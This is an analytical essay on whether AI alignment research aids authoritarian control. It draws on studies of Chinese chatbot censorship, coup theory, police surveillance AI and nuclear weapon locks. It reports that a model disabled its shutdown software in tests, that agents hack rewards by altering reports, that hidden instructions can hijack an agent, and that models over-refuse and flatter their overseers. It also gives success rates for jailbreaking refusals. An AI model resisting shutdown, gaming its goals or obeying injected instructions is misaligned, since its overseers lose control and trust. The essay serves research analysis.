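China's standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups: eight violations of "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The group on socialist values comes first and covers subversion of state power, harm to the national image and threats to national unity, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, reads this order as giving priority to the regime's political security.

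To test a model, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and should update the bank every month. At least 90% of the model's answers to sampled questions must be free of these risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

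Chinese regulators expect a chatbot to answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so one that avoided all talk of Chinese politics would fail their requirements. They want it to refuse some political questions and give acceptable answers to the rest. Safety researchers similarly try to make a model refuse to help with a pathogen but still help a student with biology homework. Techniques that reduce needless refusals can make censorship less noticeable as well as making chatbots more useful.

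Three of the 31 risks concern subversion, national security or national unity, and the standard requires at least 50 questions on each, or 150 out of 2,000, so the required numbers do not make this mainly a political test. But companies can write more political questions, and officials seem to want them to. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC asks companies for 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard also applies its categories broadly. According to China Media Project, it classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

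Companies have reason to comply, since they must register public AI services with the CAC before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the details. In a note to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts whether the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

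### How much Chinese models censor

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

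Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false, and a user might not realize that anything was missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned democracy advocate who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models whose accuracy Pan and Xu measured.

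Pan and Xu's results point towards companies restricting these models deliberately, rather than the models simply having been trained on a censored internet. If training data were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter a great deal. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That difference also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. However, the study only observed finished models, so it could not establish the cause of the difference, and most of the models date from 2023.

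In a newer experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy, and 28.5% of those about an invented place. The gap between China and the foreign democracy was about 62 percentage points after adjustment for other features of the requests. In one case Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities and suggested official channels instead.

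This design comes close to the two-column table above, because general caution cannot explain why the same petition is acceptable in Canada. As a related check, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and seeing whether the model still refuses.

The models also refused 60% of requests that would help people act together, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap remained even for pro-government requests, where refusals rose from 24% to 54% when the user wanted to mobilise others. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, often leaving harsh criticism alone but removing posts that might bring people onto the streets.

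American models showed weaker versions of these patterns. They refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten models, most of them American, refused 34% of requests to criticize governments in countries with restrictive speech laws, but 14% in freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi and fulfilled every request for one against Donald Trump. Nobody has shown that Beijing arranged this. Developers may have trained the models to be careful about local laws, in which case a safety measure would be accidentally working as censorship.

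### What a censor gains

Since long before chatbots, the Chinese state has required internet companies to monitor and censor what their users write, and it can fine or close those that fail. It also blocks foreign services, including ChatGPT since February 2023. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that a government determined to censor AI can just ban the models it dislikes.

However, without refusal training and filters, the Chinese government would have to choose between keeping chatbots from the public and tolerating what they said. Officials can delete a post after someone has written it, but a chatbot composes a new answer for every user, far too many for people to check. With those techniques, the government can allow hundreds of registered services and still keep most of them away from forbidden subjects. This is a real benefit to the regime, and much of the technology behind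 it came from alignment research.

Further help would not necessarily add much. The basic methods are public, and three of the four Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested date from 2023 and already refused some political questions. DeepSeek-R1-Safe was built from an open Chinese model using Chinese chips. The premise that outside help makes the regime's AI more obedient therefore looks weak for ordinary political refusals.

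The censorship can also be broader than is useful to the regime. The four models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking anyone to act. Confusion doesn't seem to explain these refusals, because when the models were asked to classify such requests instead of helping with them, the three that completed the exercise correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The developers probably had little reason to permit it, since a company may suffer for an answer that offends officials but seldom for an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues point out that this can deprive the regime of information, because rulers learn about corrupt officials and failed policies from complaints.

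The models' refusals can also be bypassed. An automated search for new wordings overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. The search could try up to 64 times per request, more than most people would, and it used a separate set of 144 requests on authoritarian politics instead of the petitions and flyers. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary. Open models can also be retrained. DeepSeek's engineers warned that this could undo R1's safety protections, and it could undo political refusals as well.

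A censor can tolerate more failed refusals than someone trying to prevent a pandemic. If 99 people in 100 give up after one refusal, political censorship has largely worked, because a movement needs many people. Protection against biological weapons can fail if the hundredth person is a capable terrorist. Crude refusal training therefore already gives a censor much of what it needs, and the advanced work on disguised requests helps public safety more than it helps censorship.

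That work could still do political harm. The people who persist after a refusal are likely to include journalists and organisers. Ball and Hackemann note that some critics of alignment research see jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like the software people use to get around internet blocks. Two American models, Claude and Gemini, refused fairly often and usually kept refusing when requests were reworded, while the Chinese models were strict but easy to get around. Making refusals withstand rewording, which Chinese developers seem unable to do, would do the most to stop criminals misusing their models, but it would also close off dissidents' remaining ways around censorship.

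A model that is strict about political topics can still be unsafe in other ways. In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues ran 1,260 safety tests for *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* and judged 12% of the answers from a version of DeepSeek-R1 unsafe, against 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A company can train a model to avoid questions about Tiananmen but not questions about explosives, or the reverse. A list of dangerous biology questions would therefore not help a Chinese developer hide the events of 1989, but a better training method could help it make a model avoid both subjects.

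Other safety work is even less useful to a censor. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon yields information about weapons. Its designers may have useful ideas about testing in general, but Chinese regulators already run large political tests of their own. Protecting models from theft might stop a dissident from obtaining a private copy and removing its restrictions, but the regime gains little from this because Chinese companies publish so many of their models.

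Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they ask companies to open their methods and data to independent auditors, and researchers to build tests for suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation. They also favour competition among many models, public education about AI censorship, and more openness from researchers about how others could misuse their work. These remedies suit democracies best. A Chinese user cannot easily switch to a foreign model that the government has blocked, and a state that orders censorship will not punish companies for it. Outside tests would still help foreigners decide which Chinese models to trust, while giving a censor almost no help.

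### Controlling words and controlling actions

Everything so far concerns what a model tells people, whereas loss of control concerns what a system does. Ball and Hackemann explicitly distinguish their subject from loss of control, since they worry about people who deliberately misuse alignment, not AI that pursues its own goals. A chatbot that recites the official history perfectly can still delete files without permission when a company gives it access to its computers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that often disabled its shutdown software in Fangcun's tests, comes from a company that helped draft China's safety standard, which does not include loss of control among its 31 risks.

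Only some techniques serve both safety and censorship. RLHF can discourage a model from resisting shutdown and from criticising the government, because raters can score actions as well as sentences. A keyword filter can censor a chatbot's answers but can do little about an agent that copies itself to another server. Software that pauses an agent before it sends money or changes a password doesn't affect whether a chatbot tells the truth about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

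Censorship and protection against loss of control differ partly in whom they restrain. Censorship keeps users from getting answers that the operator wants to withhold, while protection against loss of control keeps the AI system from acting against the operator. A method for stopping a runaway agent therefore does little to help officials censor chatbots, but it may be more useful to a police force that wants agents to watch people and act on what they find.

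## Would controllable AI make surveillance and coercion more reliable?

A government that wants to jail its critics or clear protesters from a square relies on police officers, clerks, guards and soldiers, who can stall, warn the victims, refuse, or turn on the government. AI that watches people and acts on what it finds could make a ruler less dependent on these workers. How much this would strengthen repression depends on how much human reluctance restrains rulers now, and on whether the AI would be more dependable.

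### The general who hesitated

China's best-known case of reluctance is General Xu Qinxian, who in May 1989 commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed near Beijing. A six-hour recording of his closed trial recently appeared online, and Torigian (2026) uses it in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* to work out what Xu actually did.

On 17 May Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided to impose martial law on Beijing. The next day Xu left a hospital there, where he was being treated for kidney stones, to receive his orders, which were to bring his army into the city. Xu replied that the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution, and that the police and the Beijing garrison could cope without him. He warned that the crowds contained good people as well as bad, so commanders who carried out the order poorly would go down in history as villains.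 He said he was unwilling to take part.

He still telephoned the order to his army. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead it after all, and he began issuing instructions. He didn't know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, had decided the night before to remove him from command.

At his trial Xu denied that he had refused anything. He cited a 1980 party document that allowed officials to keep their objections but required them to carry out decisions, except in an emergency where doing so would immediately cause serious harm. Torigian thinks the case was ambiguous. But Yang had little reason to wait for clarity, because an officer who wavered over a deployment might waver again at a worse moment, and others might follow him. News of Xu's trouble reached the students immediately.

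His hesitation did not stop the crackdown. The 38th Group Army went into Beijing without him. Residents blocked its first attempt on 20 May, but the killings followed two weeks later. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals had also called for a peaceful solution, and the party's general secretary would not enforce martial law. A disciplined organisation can evidently replace one reluctant commander overnight. Refusal restrains a ruler only when so many people refuse that the replacements run out, or when the ruler expects this and never gives the order. The second case is hard to measure because there is no order to record and nobody is tried for disobeying it.

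China's current leader, Xi Jinping, seems to take the possibility seriously. He has told officers that the party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal and the enemy did not sway a single soldier, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Xu's trial. Torigian describes military hesitation in an emergency as Xi's greatest fear.

### An army that can turn on its ruler

Soldiers can overthrow a ruler as well as hesitate. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The guardianship dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. He can keep it weak and risk defeat by rebels or foreign enemies, or strengthen it and risk a coup.

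McMahon and Slantchev turn the problem into a simple game. A ruler gives a general an army of strength *m*, while the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever comes out on top must then face some other threat of strength *T*, such as a rebellion or an invasion. For a general of standard competence, the chance that a coup succeeds is *m*/(*m* + 1), and the chance that the army then defeats the threat is *m*/(*m* + *T*). A loyal general keeps privileges worth *b*, a successful plotter gains the whole prize, worth 1, and attempting a coup costs *c*. A coup is therefore worth attempting when:

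[*m*/(*m* + *T*)] × [*m*/(*m* + 1) − *b*] > *c*

Suppose the army is four times as strong as the guards, so a coup has an 80% chance of success. Suppose also that the general's privileges are worth 0.4 and a coup costs him 0.1. If the outside threat has a strength of only 1, the left side is 0.32 and the general should attempt a coup. If the threat has a strength of 20, the left side falls to about 0.07 and he should stay loyal, because he would probably seize power and then lose it to the rebels.

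For this reason McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma is wrong. A serious threat tends to keep generals loyal, and a ruler who knows how serious it is can always prevent a coup with some mix of privileges for the army and limits on it. The danger arises when the ruler knows less about the threat than his generals do. If he underestimates it, his army will be loyal but too weak to defeat it. If he overestimates it, he may arm a general who knows the threat is small and so has less reason to stay loyal.

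A general can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because they often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers can expect careers under the next government, so they have little reason to fire on a crowd to save the present one. They reliably fight only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. Xu's remark about historic villains fits this account fairly well, since he was already thinking about who would judge him later.

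Rulers can gain some protection by sharing power. Regimes founded in rebellion tend to last a long time, which Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* attributes to leaders sharing power with the commanders who fought beside them. The Chinese Communist Party came to power this way, and in 1989 Deng could draw on his standing as a revolutionary elder whom soldiers regarded as one of their own. Xi has no such history, and Torigian asks whether the army would kill as readily for him as it did for Deng.

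### Replacing the general with a machine

If a ruler could hand the general's job to an AI system that always followed his orders, the condition for a coup would no longer apply, because there would be no general to tempt. The ruler could make the force as strong as he could afford. He wouldn't need to share power or privileges with its commanders, or worry that they would wait to see who was winning an uprising before taking sides. Citizens would lose the protection of officers' consciences, and also of their ambition and self-interest, which have probably done more to limit rulers.

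An unreliable AI system would be harder for a ruler to tolerate than an unreliable general. He can promote the general, recruit him from a favoured group or threaten his family, but none of this works on software. Failures may also come all at once, because copies of one model share its flaws. An army can absorb the desertion of 1% of its soldiers in a year, but a 1% annual chance that every copy of a model turns on its operator together adds up to nearly a 10% chance within a decade. A prudent ruler would keep such a system away from weapons until engineers had made it obedient.

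This leads to the argument that alignment removes a natural limit on power. Tyrants have always depended on large numbers of people, who get tired, leak secrets, quarrel and occasionally refuse orders. Unreliable AI would preserve some of that limit, because a tyrant could not safely replace those people with it, but reliable AI would not. Researchers who make AI obedient to prevent accidents would therefore remove one of the few checks on rulers whom no court or election can restrain.

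The argument applies to fewer cases than it first appears. If an AI system is capable enough to run a police state and nobody controls it, citizens are no better off, because power passes from the ruler to the system. Unreliability could protect them only if the system is capable enough to replace human enforcers but not so capable that its failure would be a disaster for everyone. Even then, the ruler would have to notice the danger and hold back from using the system.

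### What Chinese police bought

Chinese police forces bought a great deal of AI in its early years, which suggests they did not wait for it to become dependable. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) documents these purchases with data on facial recognition. The study used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and collected nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It matched the contracts with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed. In one from August 2018, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

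Local security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest, with the largest rise in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather could predict. A storm may keep a crowd at home, but it is unlikely to change a police budget directly.

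It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most surveillance where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, responded to the same kinds of weather. Weather that normally encourages unrest led to less of it where the security agencies had already acquired more AI. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, had no such effect, so it is unlikely that prefectures had less unrest simply because they were richer or more technically advanced.

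This is good but indirect evidence that the technology helped suppress unrest. A police force that invests heavily in facial recognition may also be improving in other ways, and the comparison with hospitals would not show that. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors its press, although the researchers argue that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

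Agencies that had bought more facial recognition also went on to hire fewer police, and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. This made them slightly less dependent on people, though the remaining officers would still have to act in a crisis. The purchases also strengthened the companies that supplied the technology. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 48.6%, and many of the extra products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression was helping to pay for China's AI industry, which makes the police less likely to have to wait for foreign help.

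### Tools that already obey

Hardly any of this needed advances in controllability. Police needed better image recognition, cheaper cameras and huge collections of photographs. A facial-recognition system compares a face with a list and reports likely matches. Its usual error is to identify the wrong person. It cannot object to the list or pursue a plan of its own, so an American method for stopping a runaway agent would not have helped the police. The contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied were all signed before companies released the first widely used chatbots trained with RLHF.

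More recent uses are less clear-cut. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* describes AI at every stage of Chinese criminal justice, summarising a longer report that the think tank produced with the Human Rights Foundation. Surveillance systems help police identify and detain suspects. In court, AI helps draft indictments and prison sentences, and in some prisons cameras monitor inmates' facial expressions and emotions. The Chinese government also supports developing language models for Uyghur and Tibetan, explicitly to monitor what people say online in those languages, inside China and abroad.

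The prison cameras are narrow tools like the ones on the street, whether or not anyone can really read emotions from a face. The language models, however, depend partly on alignment research. A prosecutor wants a model that follows the required format, sticks to the case file and doesn't invent a witness, and methods like RLHF train models to follow such instructions. But these methods have been public for years, and in a system weighted heavily towards convictions, a prosecutor with a badly drafted indictment will usually still win. ASPI's article describes what the systems are for but doesn't measure how many more people are convicted or silenced because of them. It is better evidence that the Chinese state uses AI throughout its justice system than that more obedient AI would make that system harsher.

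*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes city-wide face recognition, software that deletes social media posts, and predictive policing as sharing four features. They take in huge amounts of data, their reasoning is opaque, they make decisions automatically, and no human is in the loop. That description fits the deletion of posts better than it fits arrests. A camera system can identify a face by itself, but a person still has to make the arrest, and an officer who knows the suspect's family may falsely report that nobody was at home.

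### What errors do to citizens

The purchases of facial recognition count against the idea that unreliable technology makes rulers cautious, but they don't disprove it, because the technology's errors mostly hurt people other than the ruler. When a camera wrongly identifies a shopkeeper as a wanted protester, the shopkeeper spends the night in a cell and the police chief may still get credit for an arrest. A regime that doesn't answer to independent courts suffers very little from such mistakes. Unreliability restrains a ruler when it threatens him, for example because the system might leak his secrets or lock him out.

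Errors give some protection to people who organise opposition, at the expense of everyone else. Imagine that police in a province of 30 million people use AI to look for 300 protest organisers, and it correctly flags 270 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other residents, the police receive about 300,000 innocent names, more than a thousand for each organiser flagged, and can't visit them all. If engineers cut the rate of false alarms to 0.01%, the list includes only about 3,000 innocent people. Nearly 300,000 people then no longer risk a visit for no reason, but almost every organiser can expect one.

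This example concerns accuracy, which is different from controllability, since a perfectly obedient system can still confuse two faces. But an agent that ignores half its instructions would create a similar problem for the police. In both cases, a better system would help the police crush an organised opposition while harassing fewer bystanders. Anyone who argues that faulty AI protects citizens therefore has to weigh the harm to bystanders against the benefit to organisers who stay free.

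A regime has reason to prefer accurate repression to random terror, because punishment deters protest only if protesters are punished more than others. If police punish 30% of those who join a protest and 1% of those who stay at home, joining adds 29 percentage points to a person's risk. If errors raise the risk of staying at home to 20%, joining adds only ten points, and some people may conclude that they have little left to lose. Faulty AI might still serve a regime that aims to scare everyone, since people who see a neighbour disappear don't know the error rate, and the uncertainty may be frightening in itself.

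### Agents that act

Once an AI system can act by itself, how well it obeys limits how reliably a state can use it for surveillance and coercion. Suppose a provincial police force orders an AI agent to prevent a march planned for Sunday. The agent reads private messages, ranks the likely organisers, cancels their train tickets, freezes their bank accounts and sends patrols to their homes. No officer checks the hundreds of decisions it makes.

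An unreliable agent could embarrass or endanger the police at any of these steps. If its goal is a low number of reported gatherings, altering the reports may be the easiest way to reach it. Both American and Chinese developers have seen this kind of reward hacking. The agent might also freeze the account of a party secretary's daughter because she had mentioned the march to a friend. An activist who guessed how it worked could post a message with hidden instructions to publish the list of informers. Because these errors would harm the police as well as the public, even a callous police chief would have reason not to use the agent, and better controllability would give him the confidence to use it.

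In such a case, the third premise, that more obedient AI is more useful for repression, is clearly right. It is less clear whether China would need outside help to make its AI more obedient. A plain instruction was enough to stop DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from resisting shutdown in nearly all of Fangcun's tests, and GLM-5.2 withstood the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it. These results are far from a guarantee that an agent would follow instructions in a real police operation, but they suggest that Chinese developers are making their agents more obedient for ordinary commercial reasons, since customers such as banks also want agents that resist hijacking.

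Autocracies may be particularly bad at keeping AI under control. Tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that alignment is a precise technical problem, and that a ruler who fires people for bringing bad news about it will not solve it. On this view, an autocrat who builds a very powerful AI system is more likely to lose control of it than to rule the world with it. But the essay also gives a counterexample. Stalin promoted Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories failed to improve Soviet harvests, over the country's geneticists, yet he also employed nuclear physicists who built him an atomic bomb. Rulers can tolerate experts when they badly want the result. McMahon and Slantchev found something similar in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of the 27 senior commanders from the last two years of the war with Iran, although a common theory predicted that he would replace proven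 commanders with loyal mediocrities as soon as the fighting ended.

Tetraspace also describes a trap for people who want to help. Safety researchers might see that if they turn a ruler down, he will hire someone incompetent who could get everyone killed. So they serve him loyally and do the job well, and the world survives under his control. Foreign governments that offer technical assistance could be in much the same position.

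One form of safety help might make coercion less reliable. If a practice for keeping humans in command requires an officer to approve every serious action by an AI agent, it brings back a person who can refuse. How much this protects anyone depends on how many officers there are and who picks them. A ruler who needs the cooperation of 50,000 soldiers has to worry about the mood of the society they come from. But 50 approvers could satisfy a requirement for human control just as well, and he can choose them personally, pay them extravagantly and watch them all day.

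### Whose orders the machine follows

The argument so far assumes that only the ruler gives orders. But an obedient force will also obey anyone else who gets the right credentials, so the guardianship dilemma returns in another form. A general who plans an ordinary coup has to sound out other officers, and any of them may report him. A security minister with access to an AI-run police force could skip those conversations. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Such a group might consist of the ruler's own subordinates, or of the engineers who train the system, if they could secretly make it loyal to themselves.

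Controllability alone doesn't protect a ruler from someone else taking command of his AI. He would also need strict limits on who can give it commands, and a way to check that it doesn't secretly obey anyone else. Barez and colleagues recommend more work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, as a defence against domination by governments. A dictator could use the same methods to check his police AI for hidden obedience to someone else. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and after 1989 China asked the United States for help with coded locks.

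In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reply argues that a person who tries to seize power with AI would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If this is right, unreliable AI should deter a clever plotter, but a reckless one might ignore the risk and lose control of the AI, which would harm other countries too. Better controllability would make such a coup attempt less dangerous to the world but more attractive to the plotter. The outcome may matter little to the citizens of an autocracy, since the coup would replace one unaccountable ruler with another.

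### False comfort

Obedience can also harm the ruler who gets it. Xu's objection in 1989 was a warning to his superiors as well as a refusal, and within two days Beijing residents had stopped his army in the streets. An obedient AI system would have set off as ordered, and would have reported the risk only if someone had asked about it or had trained the system to report bad news unprompted.

Training may instead teach a system to tell officials what they want to hear. If the raters in RLHF are interior ministry officials who like to read that the public is content, the model will tend to report contentment. The information it works from may also be misleading, because people who know the state is watching hide their opinions, censors delete complaints, and local officials make their own figures look better. The ruler then believes the system's reassuring reports, perhaps more readily than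 he would believe a minister's, because a machine has no career to protect.

AI that flatters a dictator could be dangerous for him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the guardianship dilemma is worst when a ruler misjudges the threats he faces, and flattery would make his judgment worse. He might underpay the army because the country seemed calm, or order a crackdown that the system had predicted would be easy. An honest system could help him see which province was about to revolt and how seriously to take his generals' warnings, and so make a coup less likely even if every soldier were still human. Alignment research aims at honest models, so some of its best results would be useful to a dictator who was willing to listen.

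Many dictators don't want to hear bad news, and Chinese models already refuse even criticism that doesn't call for action, which suggests that their developers would rather avoid trouble than keep leaders informed. Falsely reassuring leaders could therefore stop obedient AI from entrenching a regime, but it would do much less to protect the people the regime represses in the meantime. A ruler who wrongly believes he is popular can still rely on an obedient agent to freeze the right protester's bank account.

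## What did nuclear locks do for the governments that installed them?

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever it orders their use, and never at any other time. Military planners call this the always/never problem. Measures that help with one half of the problem often make the other half worse. If a colonel at a remote base can fire a missile by himself, an enemy can't disable the missile by cutting the telephone line to the capital. But the colonel can also start a war that his government doesn't want.

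Even when each officer is very trustworthy, having many of them creates some risk. Suppose a country spreads its weapons among 1,000 military units, and each unit has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using a weapon without orders. The chance that at least one unit does so is about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. If locks cut each unit's chance by 99%, the 30-year risk falls to about 0.3%. But a unit that can't get the code can't use its weapons. If an enemy cut off 50 of the 1,000 units at the start of a war, the government would lose the use of their weapons even if the bombs were undamaged.

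In 1962 the United States adopted coded locks called permissive action links (PALs), accepting some of this drawback to prevent unauthorized use.

### The sentry and the bomb

The American government first wanted the locks because of its allies, according to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks' history. He writes that the locks are also meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, and rogue or pressured American troops. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe and Turkey, where allied forces would carry some of them into battle. The weapons were supposed to stay under American control until a president released them.

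Members of a congressional committee toured these bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and found that this control was weak. Aircraft carrying working nuclear bombs stood ready on runways with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry in Germany told the visitors he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly tried to take off, and Agnew told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

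President John F. Kennedy read the committee's report and stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies while officials studied the problem. In June 1962 he ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe, but not for those elsewhere. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, a transcription of a partly censored copy, gives the order's title as "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO".

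The Cuban missile crisis came four months later, before the locks had reached the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The warheads were in American custody, but Turkey controlled the missiles. Kennedy had orders sent to the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Without locks, Kennedy had to rely on that officer to destroy the missiles in time.

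American generals were a worry too. Thomas Power commanded the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. One of his subordinates, General Horace Wade, later said he had worried that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force himself.

### How the locks changed

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It is basically an electrical switch, and the code closes the circuits that arm the weapon. The earliest locks used three-digit mechanical combinations. Later ones had longer combinations, so that two people could each know half and neither could open the lock alone.

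Engineers divided the later locks into categories. The published history describes them roughly as follows:

| Category | Digits in code | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which a crew opened by plugging in a portable device |
| B | 4 | A similar switch for bombs, which a crew could operate from the cockpit |
| C | 6 | A limit on wrong guesses |
| D | 6 | Several codes for one weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it |
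| F | 12 | A much longer code, and disabling of the weapon after repeated wrong guesses |

Without the limit on guesses, a thief could eventually try every code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all at one every ten seconds would take about 28 hours. With a six-digit code and, say, five permitted guesses, the thief would have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, however long he kept the weapon.

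A thief might also try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. The early PALs were attached to a weapon's wiring in a way that might have made this fairly easy for a skilled person. Engineers therefore moved the locks deep inside the weapon, and by 1964 they had shown that a weapon could disable itself if someone tampered with it, after which it had to go back to the factory. This protection became part of the Category D and F locks. The exact designs remain secret, so outsiders' descriptions are partly guesswork.

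PALs are one of several safeguards. They protect against someone who has a weapon and wants to use it without permission. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, also describes sensors that prevent a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real attack, such as the expected spin and change in altitude. These sensors protect against accidents, such as someone dropping a bomb. Other procedures let a launch crew check that an order comes from the national leadership.

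### How a lock moves power

A policy adopted in 1948 gave American presidents the right to decide when to use nuclear weapons, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). But before PALs, presidents had no dependable way to stop someone else from using them, because obedience to the policy at a distant airfield depended on the people guarding the bombs. The locks added a physical barrier to the rule.

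Nuclear locks shift power over a weapon from whoever has it to whoever has the code. Without locks, a captain in charge of a nuclear missile battery near a border can fire if his crew cooperates, even if he has orders not to. If the government installs locks and keeps the codes at a headquarters 500 miles away, the captain still has the missiles, the crew and the launch equipment, but he can't produce a nuclear explosion until headquarters sends the code. Rebels who overrun the battery can't use the warheads either.

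The change affects people differently:

| Person or group | Without a lock | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Officer in charge of the weapon | Can use it against orders | Needs the code, but can still refuse to fire |
| Allied army that seizes it | May be able to use it | Has a weapon it can't detonate |
| Thief | May be able to use it | Has a weapon he can't detonate |
| Officer who keeps the codes | No special power | Can help unlock weapons or hold them back |
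| National leader | Relies on officers not to fire without orders | Has a physical barrier against unauthorized use |

PALs don't limit what the leader may order. Knight-Boyle notes that only the president can order a nuclear attack under American policy, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this arrangement. A PAL wouldn't block a reckless order from the president, because the order would still be authorized.

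The codes the president carries prove his identity when he gives an order, but they do not open the locks. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, according to Knight-Boyle, but finding them would not have enabled anyone to arm a bomb. The military distributes the unlocking codes fairly widely so that an enemy cannot prevent any American response by destroying one headquarters, though it does not give them to the people in charge of individual weapons. Presidents have also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. A lock therefore centralizes command only as far as the government centralizes the codes. If ten regional commanders have them, any of the ten could misuse them.

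The protection also weakens once a war begins. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, points out that American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized any. It argues that the danger grows after a first limited strike, when the government most needs to control what happens next.

### Why the armed forces resisted

Scholars of nuclear command distinguish two ways of dealing with the always/never problem. Under *assertive* command, leaders keep tight central control and officers can do little without them. Under *delegative* command, officers are free and equipped to act if they lose contact with the capital. Assertive command is better at preventing unauthorized use, but an enemy can more easily paralyse the force by killing the leaders or cutting their communications.

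PALs pushed the United States towards assertive command, and many officers disliked them. They feared that in a crisis a lock might malfunction or the code might not arrive, and they stood to lose some independence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given what the military needed to do with them. Bellovin says that "PAL" originally stood for "Prohibited Action Link", which was changed to "Permissive Action Link" to placate the armed forces.

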